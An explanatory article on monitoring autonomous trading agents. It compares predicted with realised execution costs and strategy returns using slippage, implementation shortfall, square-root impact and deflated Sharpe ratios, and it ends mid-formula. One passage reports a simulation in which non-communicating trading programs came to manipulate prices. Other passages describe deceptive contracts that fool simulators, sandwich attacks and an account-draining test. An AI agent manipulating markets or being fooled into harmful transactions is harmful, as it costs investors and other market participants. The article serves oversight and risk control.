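# Post-trade monitoring of autonomous trading agents

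## How a trading agent's results are checked against its predictions

Post-trade monitoring compares a trading program's predictions about its trades with the actual results, and follows rules for what to do when they differ. Brokers and fund managers have long done this for trading costs, and banks do it for their risk models. It matters more when no person approves each trade, because the program can keep trading on outdated assumptions about the market until someone checks.

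### What a trading agent is

A trading agent is software that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one. An execution algorithm is a simple example. When a fund manager decides to buy a million shares, the algorithm spreads the purchase over the day in small pieces so that other traders do not notice a large buyer and raise their prices. The algorithm decides only when to buy and how much at a time. This sort of automation is old and very common. According to Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, algorithms accounted for half the turnover in the cash market of India's National Stock Exchange in the 2025 financial year, up from 17% in 2011.

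Other programs also choose what to trade, by fixed rules or, more recently, with a language model. Many designs combine the two. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), an account of the vendor Hygentra's own agents, describes a model that sets the terms of each trade within a human-written framework, while a conventional engine enters and exits the market. The framework allows at most five positions at once, and nearly every position has a stop, a price at which the engine closes it to limit the loss. The model's weights stay fixed, so it does not learn between trades in the usual sense, but it can look up its past trades and their results, and its prompt instructs it to use them.

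An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. For an execution algorithm, that may be a cost formula with a few fitted parameters, and for a language model it may be little more than a page of notes.

A program that analyses the market but leaves the trade to someone else falls outside the definition. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works on software that deals directly with public ledgers, ranks systems by authority. Some systems only read data, and others propose transactions for a person to sign. Trading becomes unattended when the user delegates a limited power to execute transactions. Systems have still more authority when the agent signs transactions itself or when several agents approve one another's proposals.

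### The market terms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a quantity of an asset, often with a price limit. A fill is the execution of all or part of an order. An order for 10,000 shares can be filled in a dozen parts at slightly different prices, filled only partly, or not filled at all. Slippage is the difference between the price when the trader decided to trade and the average price the trader got. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent.

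The agent's position is what it holds after trading, and profit and loss is the change in that position's value after costs. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its last peak. Volatility measures how widely returns scatter around their average, usually as a standard deviation. A share with a daily volatility of 2% moves by less than 2% on roughly two days in three.

### One trade through the loop

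Suppose an agent decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is $50.00, or about $500,000 worth. Its world model predicts slippage of 5 basis points, or $250. It also predicts that the price will rise by 30 basis points before the close, which needs to be checked separately.

Both numbers are recorded before the order is sent, along with the time, the current price and the version of the world model that produced them. An expectation written down after the fill is of little use because the writer already knows the outcome. A language model asked afterwards what it had expected will have the outcome in its input when it generates its reply.

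On a blockchain, the prediction can be unusually concrete. Algithami describes systems that run a proposed transaction on a copy of the ledger's current state and read the resulting balances, fees and permissions before anyone signs. The prediction can still be wrong, because the ledger can change before the transaction executes. On a public network, other traders can see a pending transaction and worsen its price by placing their own transactions before and after it.

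After an agent sends an order, a person or system has to check confirmed fills, account balances and market prices to establish what happened, because the order may not have been executed. Even a completed trade may not reflect the agent's own decision. In Hygentra's account, 323 of 2,627 exits (12.3%) resulted from reconciliation jobs (routines that bring the system's records back into line with the actual account), events at the trading venue or the end of a run, rather than from the agent's stops and targets. Counting those exits with the rest would measure something other than the quality of the agent's predictions.

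Say the fills average $50.06. Slippage came to 12 basis points, or $600. The gap is the realised outcome minus the prediction, here 7 basis points. To judge whether 7 is a lot, the monitor needs to know how large the gap usually is:

standardised gap = (gap − its normal average) ÷ its normal standard deviation

If the gap on past trades averaged 1 basis point with a standard deviation of 10, this purchase scores (7 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.6. That score is ordinary and doesn't support any conclusion on its own.

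If fifty trades had independent scores averaging 0.6, chance would be a poor explanation. The average of fifty independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so 0.6 would be more than four standard deviations from zero. But the scores may not be independent. Hygentra ran a second copy of each agent beside the original, and 31% of the second copy's positions opened while the original already held the same asset in the same direction. Two such trades rise and fall together, so they count for less than two independent observations.

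Most gaps between predicted and actual results are only logged, but unusual ones are also flagged so that someone can look for the cause. A gap large or persistent enough to threaten real losses triggers a circuit breaker, a rule that stops or restricts trading regardless of the agent's judgment. If the evidence points to drift, a lasting change in how predictions relate to outcomes, the world model is recalibrated, which means changing it until its predictions match outcomes again. For example, an agent whose purchases now cost 12 basis points instead of 5 should predict 12, and should probably drop the trades that were worthwhile only at 5. The corrected model then makes the next prediction, which is checked in the same way.

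### Checks before, during and after a trade

Pre-trade checks determine whether an order is allowed, based on its size, whether the asset is on the approved list, and whether the agent has used up its daily allowance. Code can run these checks without any view of the market. Algithami's examples for blockchain accounts include a spending cap of $100 a day and a credential that expires on a set date. The account itself can enforce both, even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

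Limits during trading apply to the loss so far, the size of the position, and the number of orders per minute. They are meant to stop a program that has already gone wrong, as one did at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012, and they have to work within seconds or minutes.

Neither kind of control tests whether the agent's assumptions about the market are correct. Suppose the cost of trading a group of shares has risen from 5 basis points to 15, but the agent still predicts 5. Every order is for a permitted size and a permitted share, and if the market is rising, the account makes money and stays well within its loss limits. Only a comparison of predicted and actual slippage reveals the error. Algithami makes the general point that, even without an attacker, an agent can take technically valid actions that lose money because its assumptions are wrong or market conditions have shifted.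 In *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026), the operator disagreed with the view of the market behind two changes to his agent's strategies and rejected them, although they had passed every check in code.

A loss limit would eventually catch the faulty cost model, but only after losses had mounted, and it would also stop an agent that had an accurate model and a bad week. Profit and loss reflects both the quality of the predictions and the luck of the market, and subtracting the prediction is an attempt to separate the two.

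Comparing an agent's results with its predictions after a trade can protect only later trades. It also cannot detect harmful conduct whose results match the prediction. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by responding to one another's moves. If such a program forecast its profits correctly, the comparison would show no gap between predicted and actual results.

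### Why one bad result proves little

Trading outcomes are noisy. The price moves between decision and fill for reasons unrelated to the agent, so even a sound prediction is often wrong by a wide margin. A tight threshold therefore raises constant false alarms, while a loose one misses real changes.

To see how bad the trade-off is, suppose the same agent makes 200 such purchases a day and its standardised gaps are independent and normally distributed. An alarm set at two standard deviations in either direction will go off on about 4.6% of trades when nothing is wrong. That is about nine false alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. At four standard deviations, a false alarm comes about once in 15,800 trades, or once in nearly four months.

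If execution does worsen by 10 basis points, or one standard deviation, each purchase costs an extra $500. The tight threshold raises an alarm after about six trades on average. The loose one takes about 740, by which time the agent has lost about $370,000. Real gaps also include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so false alarms would be more frequent than these figures suggest. Tests that combine evidence from many trades perform considerably better than a threshold applied to each trade alone, but they cannot eliminate the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection.

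How long it takes to check a prediction depends heavily on what the agent predicted. Slippage in this example has a standard deviation of 10 basis points, so a worsening of 10 basis points shows up within a handful of trades. The prediction that the share would rise by 30 basis points is much harder to check, because a daily volatility of 2% is a standard deviation of 200 basis points. If there were no rise on average, it would take nearly 180 independent trades for the average shortfall to be two standard errors from zero. An agent can therefore learn within a morning that its cost model is off, but may still not know after months whether its return forecasts are any good.

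### How far agents trade on their own in late 2026

Most systems that financial firms call AI agents do not trade. The best figures come from the fourth survey of AI in UK finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. The same share used them to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

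The 46% covers much more than trading. Coding and office productivity agents were the most widespread types, and an agent that files a ticket by rule counts as acting. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for executing trades, initiating payments and similarly sensitive work, even including plans for the coming year. Firms reported these figures themselves, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that they describe the participants and not the whole sector.

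凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Barclays surveyed 410 credit investors, and 77% of the hedge funds among them gave AI a limited role in trading and execution, according to Bloomberg's *AI Isn’t Replacing Credit Hedge Fund Traders Yet, Barclays Says*. Research was its main use. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders cited the risk of rogue agents as one reason they expect to keep their jobs for a while, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

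Trading firms use agents mainly for research. Republic World describes a system at the fund manager Man Group in which one agent proposes trading ideas, another writes the code and a third tests the results for statistical significance. A mistake at this stage wastes time, but a person can still reject the idea before any money is traded. *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, in Computer Weekly, reports a speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank. She said that trading firms use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly and that having a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic.

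Firms do not yet seem well prepared for that change. Only around half of those in the British survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that controls were stronger before deployment than after it. The question covered all AI systems, so the answers do not show how many firms compare an agent's predictions with its trades.

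The brokerage Moomoo opened its platform to trading agents in April 2026. In Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, its American chief executive, who has a commercial interest in their adoption, estimates that agents could execute about 20% of its volume by the end of the year. The same article describes a 19-year-old investor whose agent looks for large options trades, scores them and buys into the best. He says his account has grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, which could be due to skill or luck. If he kept the scores, checking whether the high-scoring trades did better than the rest might help determine which.

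## Comparing predicted and realised executions

Slippage covers only the shares that an agent buys. An agent that buys the easy half of an order and gives up on the rest can have very low slippage and still miss most of the profit it sought. Fund managers therefore often use a broader measure, implementation shortfall, which also counts the profit missed on shares they failed to buy.

### The parts of implementation shortfall

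Implementation shortfall is the difference in performance between a real portfolio and a paper portfolio, an imaginary one that acquires every position in full, at the price when the decision was made and without costs. Perold (1988) named the measure in *The Implementation Shortfall*. *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) gives a well-known example. From 1979 to 1991, the paper portfolio of the Value Line investment newsletter returned 26.2% a year, while the real Value Line fund, which made the same trades slightly later, returned 16.1%.

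For a purchase, the formula in *Effective Trade Execution* (2012) amounts to:

shortfall = filled shares × (average fill price − decision price) + unfilled shares × (final price − decision price) + fees

The cost of the filled shares includes delay cost, which is the price change between the decision and the order's arrival at the market. For an agent built on a language model, this delay includes the time the model takes to generate its answer. The rest of the cost is the difference between the arrival price and the average fill price, and it consists mostly of the spread and price impact. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices on offer, and a buyer in a hurry pays about half of it. *Numerical methods for an optimal order execution problem* (2010) describes price impact as the market's adverse reaction to the order itself.

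Leinweber points out that nobody can observe the true cost of a trade, because it depends on what the price would have been without the trade. The shortfall is a substitute that combines the agent's own impact with price moves that would have happened anyway. *David vs Goliath (You against the Markets)* (2016) proposes counting only the price jumps caused by the trader's own trades as impact, and attributing the rest to other participants. This is sensible in principle, but the monitor still has to decide which trade caused which jump.

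Another option is to compare the agent's average price with the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the market over the same period. *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* argues that this comparison measures the quality of execution, while the shortfall measures the trading costs of an investment strategy. Monitoring an agent that chooses what to trade as well as how to trade it requires both measures.

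### Predicting the cost with the square-root formula

Most recent work on price impact starts from the same formula:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's daily trading volume, σ is its daily volatility and Y is a constant fitted to past trades. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far.

Suppose an agent decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50.00. The stock trades 4 million shares a day, its daily volatility is 2% (200 basis points), and Y, estimated from past trades, is 0.9. The predicted impact by the end of the order is 0.9 × 200 × √(10,000 ÷ 4,000,000), or 9 basis points. The early shares cost less. If the agent buys at a steady rate and the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, the average impact per share is two-thirds of the final impact, or 6 basis points. Half of a two-cent spread adds 2 basis points,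 so the predicted cost is 8 basis points.

The most thorough test of the formula is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). They used almost eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify trading accounts and cover all liquid stocks. For each stock, they estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 if the formula is right. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Estimates from simulated data that followed the square root exactly had a standard deviation of 0.062, so chance accounts for nearly all of the variation between stocks.

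Y is less settled. It averaged 0.842 in Tokyo but varied between stocks, and Sato and Kanazawa leave open what determines it and whether it shifts when an exchange changes its rules. An agent therefore has to estimate Y from its own trades and keep checking it. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, refitted Y for Apple shares every week, using the previous 20 trading days. Over 32 weeks it ranged from 0.63 to 1.01, so the predicted impact of the same order could differ by 60% between weeks. His data did not identify traders, and he estimates that this roughly doubled his values of Y because trades by several people can look like one large order. An agent avoids this problem because it can identify its own trades.

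The formula leaves out how fast the agent trades and why. In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), who also use Tokyo data, describe impact as roughly independent of how long an order takes and how many pieces it is split into. They shuffled the traders' identities to create artificial orders out of unrelated trades, and these had the same impact as real ones. They conclude that impact is mechanical and does not depend on what the trader knows. If so, a cost model doesn't need to distinguish an agent's well-informed trades from its poorly informed ones.

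The formula does much worse on Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange for cryptocurrency derivatives. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compares large orders placed there through the exchange's built-in tool, which trades in regular slices and displays the whole plan publicly, with large orders that traders split privately. The exponent for the public orders was 0.303, well below one half, and the impact of the private orders did not follow a simple power of size. Orders for the same share of daily volume also had different impacts depending on how quickly the trader executed them. A cost model carried over from the stock market could therefore be wrong on Hyperliquid from an agent's first trade, before any drift.

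Even where the formula holds, live predictions will be less accurate than these studies suggest. Barone and Lillo, for example, measured volume and volatility over the 24 hours that began with each order, whereas an agent has to forecast both before it trades.

### One order from prediction to gap

The agent expects to pay 8 basis points on its 10,000 shares, or $400. By the time the order reaches the market, the price is $50.02. The agent buys 9,000 shares at an average of $50.07 and cancels the rest, and the price ends the day at $50.50. Ignoring fees, the shortfall is as follows:

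| Part | Calculation | Cost | Basis points of the $500,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 9,000 × $0.02 | $180 | 3.6 |
| Spread and impact | 9,000 × $0.05 | $450 | 9.0 |
| Unfilled shares | 1,000 × $0.50 | $500 | 10.0 |
| Total | | $1,130 | 22.6 |

The realised cost was 22.6 basis points, nearly three times the predicted 8. This gap of 14.6 basis points is small if gaps on similar orders average zero with a standard deviation of 80 basis points, because the standardised gap is then only 14.6 ÷ 80, or about 0.18. If the gaps are also normally distributed, six orders in seven would miss by more than that even with a perfect model.

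Comparing each part of the trading cost is more informative than comparing totals. The agent predicted 8 basis points for spread and impact, which came to 9. Nearly all of the gap between the predicted and realised totals came from delay and unfilled shares, for which the agent had made no prediction. The monitor should either compare only the parts the agent predicted or require a prediction for every part, including how much of the order the agent expects to fill.

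Unfilled shares can also make an agent's performance look better than it was. If the price had ended at $49.50, the 1,000 missing shares would have counted as a saving of $500, leaving a shortfall of $130, or 2.6 basis points. The agent would have appeared to beat its prediction because it failed to finish its order. The choice of final price affects the result just as much, so the monitor needs a fixed rule for it, such as using the day's closing price.

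### Standardising by volatility and order size

A standard deviation of 80 basis points is realistic for a slow order. Eisler and Muhle-Karbe (2024), in *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost*, derive the noise in the cost of an order that trades at a steady rate. In dollars, the variance is σ²Q²T ÷ 3, where T is the time the order takes. Dividing by the size of the order gives the standard deviation of the cost per share:

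standard deviation = σ × √(T ÷ 3)

With σ at 200 basis points a day, an order that takes about three hours, just under half the trading day, has a standard deviation of 80 basis points. The purchase in the previous section had a standard deviation of 10 basis points, which would fit an order finished in about three minutes.

A single cut-off in basis points would therefore treat orders very differently. For a calmer stock with a daily volatility of 1% and an order that takes ten minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour day, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 9 basis points. A gap of 14.6 basis points would score 1.6 instead of 0.18, and a few more like it would deserve attention. The formula covers only price noise during execution. Delay and unfilled shares add noise of their own, so it is safer to compare the calculated standard deviation with the actual scatter of past gaps.

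Measuring the gap in basis points keeps large orders from dominating the results just because they involve more money. Size can still affect the results, because larger orders usually take longer and their predicted costs depend more on the impact formula. To check the formula, the monitor can subtract the spread, convert the average cost to a final impact and divide by σ × √(Q ÷ V), which gives an estimate of Y for each order. In the example the estimate is about 1.3, against the 0.9 that the agent assumed. Price noise gives that estimate a standard deviation of more than 12, so only an average over a great many orders is worth comparing with 0.9.

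The monitor should also compare the average gap for small orders with the average gap for large ones. Leinweber examined 13,651 share purchases by a large American pension fund in 1991, worth nearly $2 billion. Small trades that looked too easy to worry about accounted for a disproportionate share of the costs, while large trades cost less than expected. He found the same pattern in 2001 in a different investor's trades. An average over all orders could hide both errors because they partly cancel.

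Changing the benchmark can also remove some of the noise. Eisler and Muhle-Karbe modelled $500 million orders, each for 2,000 stock-index futures contracts. Measured against the arrival price, the expected cost was about 4 basis points, but the standard deviation was 58 (about $2.9 million), so even 1,000 orders would not be enough to measure the cost reliably. Using the time-weighted average market price during the order instead cut the standard deviation to about $450,000, because a general rise in the market affects both the agent's fills and the benchmark. But the agent's own buying also raises the benchmark, so this measure mainly captures the spread and other short-term costs. It could miss the cost of an agent's orders pushing the price up all day.

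### Checking a predicted range

A single predicted number does not show how uncertain the agent was. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) used the square-root formula to test whether trading costs could explain the decline of short-term trend-following funds, and allowed for an error of a factor of three to four. With an error of up to a factor of four, the example order's average impact, predicted at 6 basis points, could be between 1.5 and 24. That hardly matters for one order, because price noise is 80 basis points, but over thousands of orders the noise averages out and the error in the model remains.

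It is better for the agent to predict a range. If it expects a normal distribution with a mean of 8 basis points and a standard deviation of 80, its 90% range runs from about −124 to 140. The result of 22.6 falls inside, but a range this wide would contain almost any result, so it is more useful to check how often results fall inside their ranges over many orders. With 200 independent orders, about 180 should. If only 168 do, the shortfall is nearly three standard deviations, and the agent's ranges are probably too narrow.

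The monitor can check the whole predicted distribution by recording the percentile at which each result falls. Here it is the 57th. If the predicted distributions are right, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 over time. If they cluster near 100, costs are higher than the agent expects, and if they cluster at both ends, its predicted ranges are too narrow. An agent could still pass this check by predicting that every order will cost about the same, with a range wide enough to fit its past results. Its predictions would be right on average but useless for deciding which trades to make, so the monitor should also check whether orders with higher predicted costs actually cost more.

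### Simulating a transaction on a blockchain

An agent trading on a blockchain can simulate its exact transaction before sending it, which an agent trading shares cannot do. As Alqithami notes, Ethereum executes transactions deterministically, so the same transaction applied to the same ledger state always has the same result. After settlement, the monitor compares the predicted and actual balance changes for each asset. Any difference has a definite cause, and the monitor does not need a long series of trades to show that it is real.

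Predicted and realised executions probably differ most often because the blockchain's state changed before the transaction took effect. Many blockchain exchanges trade from a pool of two assets and set the price so that the product of the two quantities stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and $2.5 million in a digital dollar. An agent simulates spending $25,000 and, ignoring fees, correctly calculates that the pool in its current state would return 9.90 ether. If another trader spends $50,000 on ether first, the agent gets only 9.52 ether, 3.9% less than predicted.

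The other trader may have bought first by coincidence, or may have seen the agent's pending order and bought ahead of it. In the second case, selling immediately after the agent's purchase would complete what traders call a sandwich attack. The trader would receive about $50,975, a profit of about $975, mostly at the agent's expense. To protect itself, the agent can send its transaction through a private channel or set a minimum amount of ether that it will accept. With a minimum of 9.80 ether, the transaction would fail, and the agent would pay a network fee and receive no ether. That limits the loss, but the monitor has to count the failed purchase in the same way as unfilled shares.

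Barone and Lillo found that public orders on Hyperliquid moved the price by about 9 basis points less than comparable private ones, and that more traders offered to take the other side while a public order was running. Traders chose which method to use, so part of the difference may come from the traders rather than the method. Even so, an agent's monitor on Hyperliquid should learn the normal gap between predicted and realised executions separately for each method.

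A contract can also behave differently under simulation. Its code can read the time, the block number and the address that will collect the block's fees, and act differently depending on their values. Legitimate contracts do this to calculate interest, for instance, which produces small differences. A malicious contract can check for placeholder values that simulators often use, pay out generously when they are present and keep the money otherwise. Its owner can also let the simulation succeed and then change a setting before the real transaction arrives. Simulating again just before sending the transaction helps with ordinary price changes but may not help at all against a deceptive contract.

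*ChainClaw* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for blockchain agents, built on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, that makes simulation compulsory. The language model that proposes a transaction has no access to the signing keys, and every proposal goes first to a simulation module. The module gathers the current chain state and classifies the action by whether it would change the ledger. It then scores the risk, which further warnings can raise but never lower, and reports side effects and any missing data. An unsafe result goes back to the model for a new plan.

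A separate guard then applies fixed rules and a second language-model check. If the guard approves, the user sees a preview with the expected output and the estimated network fee before anyone signs the transaction. After the transaction is sent, a monitor follows it until the network confirms it or it fails.

ChainClaw scored a perfect 1.00 on every task in its developers' own benchmark. Without the simulation module, its safety score fell to 0.70 on a simple transfer and 0.65 on an attempt to drain the account. Without the guard, it scored zero on the attempt to drain the account, so simulation alone would not have been enough. But every test that would have changed the ledger stopped at the preview, and the fees were estimates. The benchmark therefore measures whether ChainClaw blocks bad transactions, and provides no evidence on how closely its previews match settled results. ChainClaw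 stores both previews and outcomes and checks for conflicts between them, so calculating the difference would be a small addition.

### Storing the prediction before the order

Rerunning the cost model after the trade with actual market conditions can make almost any result look expected. Suppose that on the day of the example order, volume fell to 1 million shares and volatility doubled to 4%. The square-root formula would then give a final impact of 36 basis points and a total cost of 26. The actual cost of 22.6 would look slightly better than predicted, and the original gap of 14.6 would disappear. But the agent decided to trade based on a predicted cost of 8, and the wrong forecasts of volume and volatility behind that prediction were part of its world model.

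The same thing happens more completely on a blockchain. If the monitor reruns the simulation on the state immediately before the transaction took effect, it will reproduce the settled result exactly, including any loss to a sandwich attack, so the gap between the predicted and realised executions will always be zero.

Changes to the agent cause a similar problem. If the operator has refitted Y since the trade, a recalculated prediction comes from a different model than the one used to make the decision. If the refit included that trade, the model has already been adjusted towards the outcome it is supposed to predict.

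*AgenticAITA* (2026) describes a trading system made up of several AI agents and estimates its trading costs by applying a formula to the results of a dry run. The formula adds the exchange fee, half the spread and a square-root impact term with a coefficient of about 0.8. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the simulated trades would have cost, but nobody can test it as a prediction because a dry run has no real fills. As printed, the formula multiplies the fee and spread by the size of the position but not the impact term, which would understate the cost of any position larger than one unit. A comparison with real fills could have exposed this kind of mistake.

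The stored record should therefore contain everything needed for the comparison. For a share order, that means the predicted cost of each part, the range, the decision price, the planned duration, the rule for choosing the final price, and the forecasts of volume and volatility. For a blockchain transaction, it means the predicted balances, the minimum acceptable amount and the number of the block on which the simulation ran. The agent should not be able to edit the record afterwards. To find out why a prediction failed, an operator can rerun the model with the actual volume, as long as the result goes into a separate field.

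The record also has to keep the original decision price when the agent changes its orders. Suppose the agent in the example cancels the order for its last 1,000 shares and places a new one at $50.50. If the monitor treats the new order as a new decision, its shortfall starts at zero and the record omits the $500. An agent that reconsiders its plan every few minutes could do this repeatedly without intending to deceive. Each new order should carry the identifier and decision price of the order it replaces.

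## Comparing simulated and live strategy returns

The return expected from a trading agent's strategy usually comes from a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past data. Live returns tend to fall short of the backtest even when the market has not changed, so a monitor that compares the two directly will find a gap before any drift has occurred.

### Choosing the best of many strategies

The usual measure of a strategy's performance is the Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the interest rate on cash, divided by its volatility. A strategy that beats cash by 5% a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

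Consider a strategy with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its return over one year is still random, with a standard deviation equal to its annual volatility, so its measured one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1. A ratio above 2 would be rare for any one such strategy. But if a developer tests 100 of them and keeps the best, the developer is picking the largest of 100 random numbers. *VST* (2026), a paper on trading agents that search for profitable signals together, gives the standard approximation for its expected value:

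expected best = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of independent trials, and s is the standard deviation of their measured Sharpe ratios. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 100 and s = 1, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680, or about 2.5.

The best of 100 worthless strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 in a one-year backtest, which most investors would consider outstanding. The figure is about 1.5 with ten strategies and about 3.2 with a thousand. With a five-year backtest, s falls to about 0.45 and the expected best of 100 falls to about 1.1, but the expected ratio in live trading is zero in every case.

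*VST* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios, and cautions that this selection inflates the figure. Holding out data for a final test does not prevent this if the developer then uses the test results to choose among strategies.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this kind of selection. It compares a strategy's measured ratio with the expected best of N worthless strategies instead of with zero:

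deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured daily Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the expected best daily ratio, and T is the number of days. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur. Φ converts the result into a confidence level between 0 and 1, and researchers often require at least 0.95.

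Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over 252 trading days, with normally distributed returns. Its daily ratio is 3.0 divided by the square root of 252, or 0.189. Measured against zero, the confidence level is 0.999, but measured against SR₀, which is 0.160, it is only 0.68. The strategy would need an annual ratio of about 4.2 to reach a level of 0.95. The chance that the strategy is skilled also depends on how common skilled strategies are, so a level of 0.68 does not mean a 68% chance of skill.

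The result depends heavily on N, the number of strategies tried, which developers rarely know. This is a particular problem with language models, which can write and test new variants with very little human effort. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies found by language models, takes N from a ledger that automatically records every distinct strategy the search evaluates, including each round of refinement. This is much safer than asking the developer for an estimate afterwards.

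A full count can also be too strict, because similar strategies are not independent trials. A hundred versions of one rule with only small differences, such as averaging prices over 50 or 51 days, will produce nearly the same returns. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses the effective number of independent trials. If the 100 strategies in the example were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the confidence level would rise from 0.68 to 0.92.

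*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows how demanding the correction becomes with many trials and little data. With 545 trials and 139 test days, the threshold SR₀ was 0.26 a day, or more than 4 a year, and none of the portfolios came close. Counting every trial may have made the threshold too high, because most of them measured other things, such as forecast accuracy. But with only 139 days of data, the threshold would be high even with far fewer trials.

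### Optimistic fills and the agent's own trades

A backtest must estimate the price at which each simulated order would have traded. A common shortcut is to use the last recorded price, which ignores the spread and any delay. Small errors add up quickly. An agent that trades the full value of its account once a day, and pays 5 basis points more per trade than the backtest assumed, loses an extra 12.6% of its account over a year.

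Limit orders, which set the worst price a trader will accept, cause a less obvious error. A simple backtest fills a limit order to buy at $50.00 whenever the price touches $50.00. In a real market, other orders at that price may be ahead in the queue. If the price touches $50.00 and rises again, the agent may get nothing, but if the price falls below $50.00, the agent gets its shares and immediately has a loss. The backtest therefore includes profitable trades that the agent would have missed.

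Different backtest programs can also produce different results from the same trading rules. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) treats this as a separate source of error, because a strategy can pass every correction for the number of trials and still have materially different Sharpe ratios from one program to another.

Historical prices also do not react to simulated orders. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the stock from the earlier examples will rise by 30 basis points. Under the square-root formula for price impact, buying 10,000 shares has an average impact of about 6 basis points, which leaves a profit. Buying 400,000 shares, a tenth of the daily volume, has an average impact of about 38 basis points, which turns the trade into a loss. A backtest without impact would show a gain of 30 basis points in both cases.

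Nobody can observe what a real price would have been without a particular order, so *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) uses simulation to measure an order's effect. The simulator fills a market with thousands of artificial traders and runs the same day twice, with and without the order. Each trader has its own stream of random numbers, so the extra order cannot change the other traders' behaviour merely by using up a random number. Any difference between the two runs is therefore the effect of the order, but only in a market whose traders behave as the programmers specified.

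### What happened to 1,726 strategies after launch

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of the gap between simulated and live returns. It covers 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten global institutions sold to professional investors between 2009 and 2025. Sellers market these strategies using backtests, so the returns are simulated before the launch date and live after it. Liu compared returns shortly before and after launch, scaling each strategy to 10% annual volatility so that riskier strategies would not dominate the results.

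For the 1,694 strategies with at least a year of live data, the mean volatility-adjusted return was 4.1% a year in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after. The equivalent Sharpe ratio fell from about 0.41 to 0.10. Between the six months before launch and the six months after, the mean return fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. In the twelve-month comparison, the mean for currency strategies fell from 3.4% to slightly below zero, while the fall for interest-rate strategies was small enough to be due to chance.

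Liu attributes the fall in returns after launch mainly to favourable markets before launch, rather than to overfitting. Returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points on average for strategies launched after an unusually poor year for their type, such as momentum or carry, and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points for those launched after the best years. When Liu subtracted the average return of similar strategies, the mean fall was only 1.3 points, although that comparison used returns without the volatility adjustment. Some of the remaining fall could be due to overfitting, but the data do not show how many versions each institution tried. Optimistic assumptions about trading costs cannot explain the fall, because the returns exclude costs both before and after launch.

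Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data, and the paper is still under review. The sample also leaves out strategies that institutions designed but never launched. Liu expects those to have done worse, so the true gap may be larger.

Predictions of risk were much more accurate than predictions of return. Only 49% of strategies were more volatile in the year after launch than in the year before, which is what chance would produce. The largest drawdown was worse for 54%, a small but statistically significant majority. A monitor can therefore trust a backtest's volatility more than its average return.

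### Correcting the baseline

Suppose a developer picks a strategy with a backtested Sharpe ratio of 3.0, but its true ratio is 0.6. Daily returns will fall short of the prediction by an average of 0.15 standard deviations from the first day. No single day will look unusual, but a test that adds up the shortfalls will eventually raise an alarm, even though nothing has changed since launch. Errors in estimated trading costs show up much sooner, often on the first day if the agent trades frequently.

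The monitor therefore needs a baseline that allows for the expected shortfall. One way is to keep only a fraction of the backtested Sharpe ratio:

fraction = v ÷ (v + s²)

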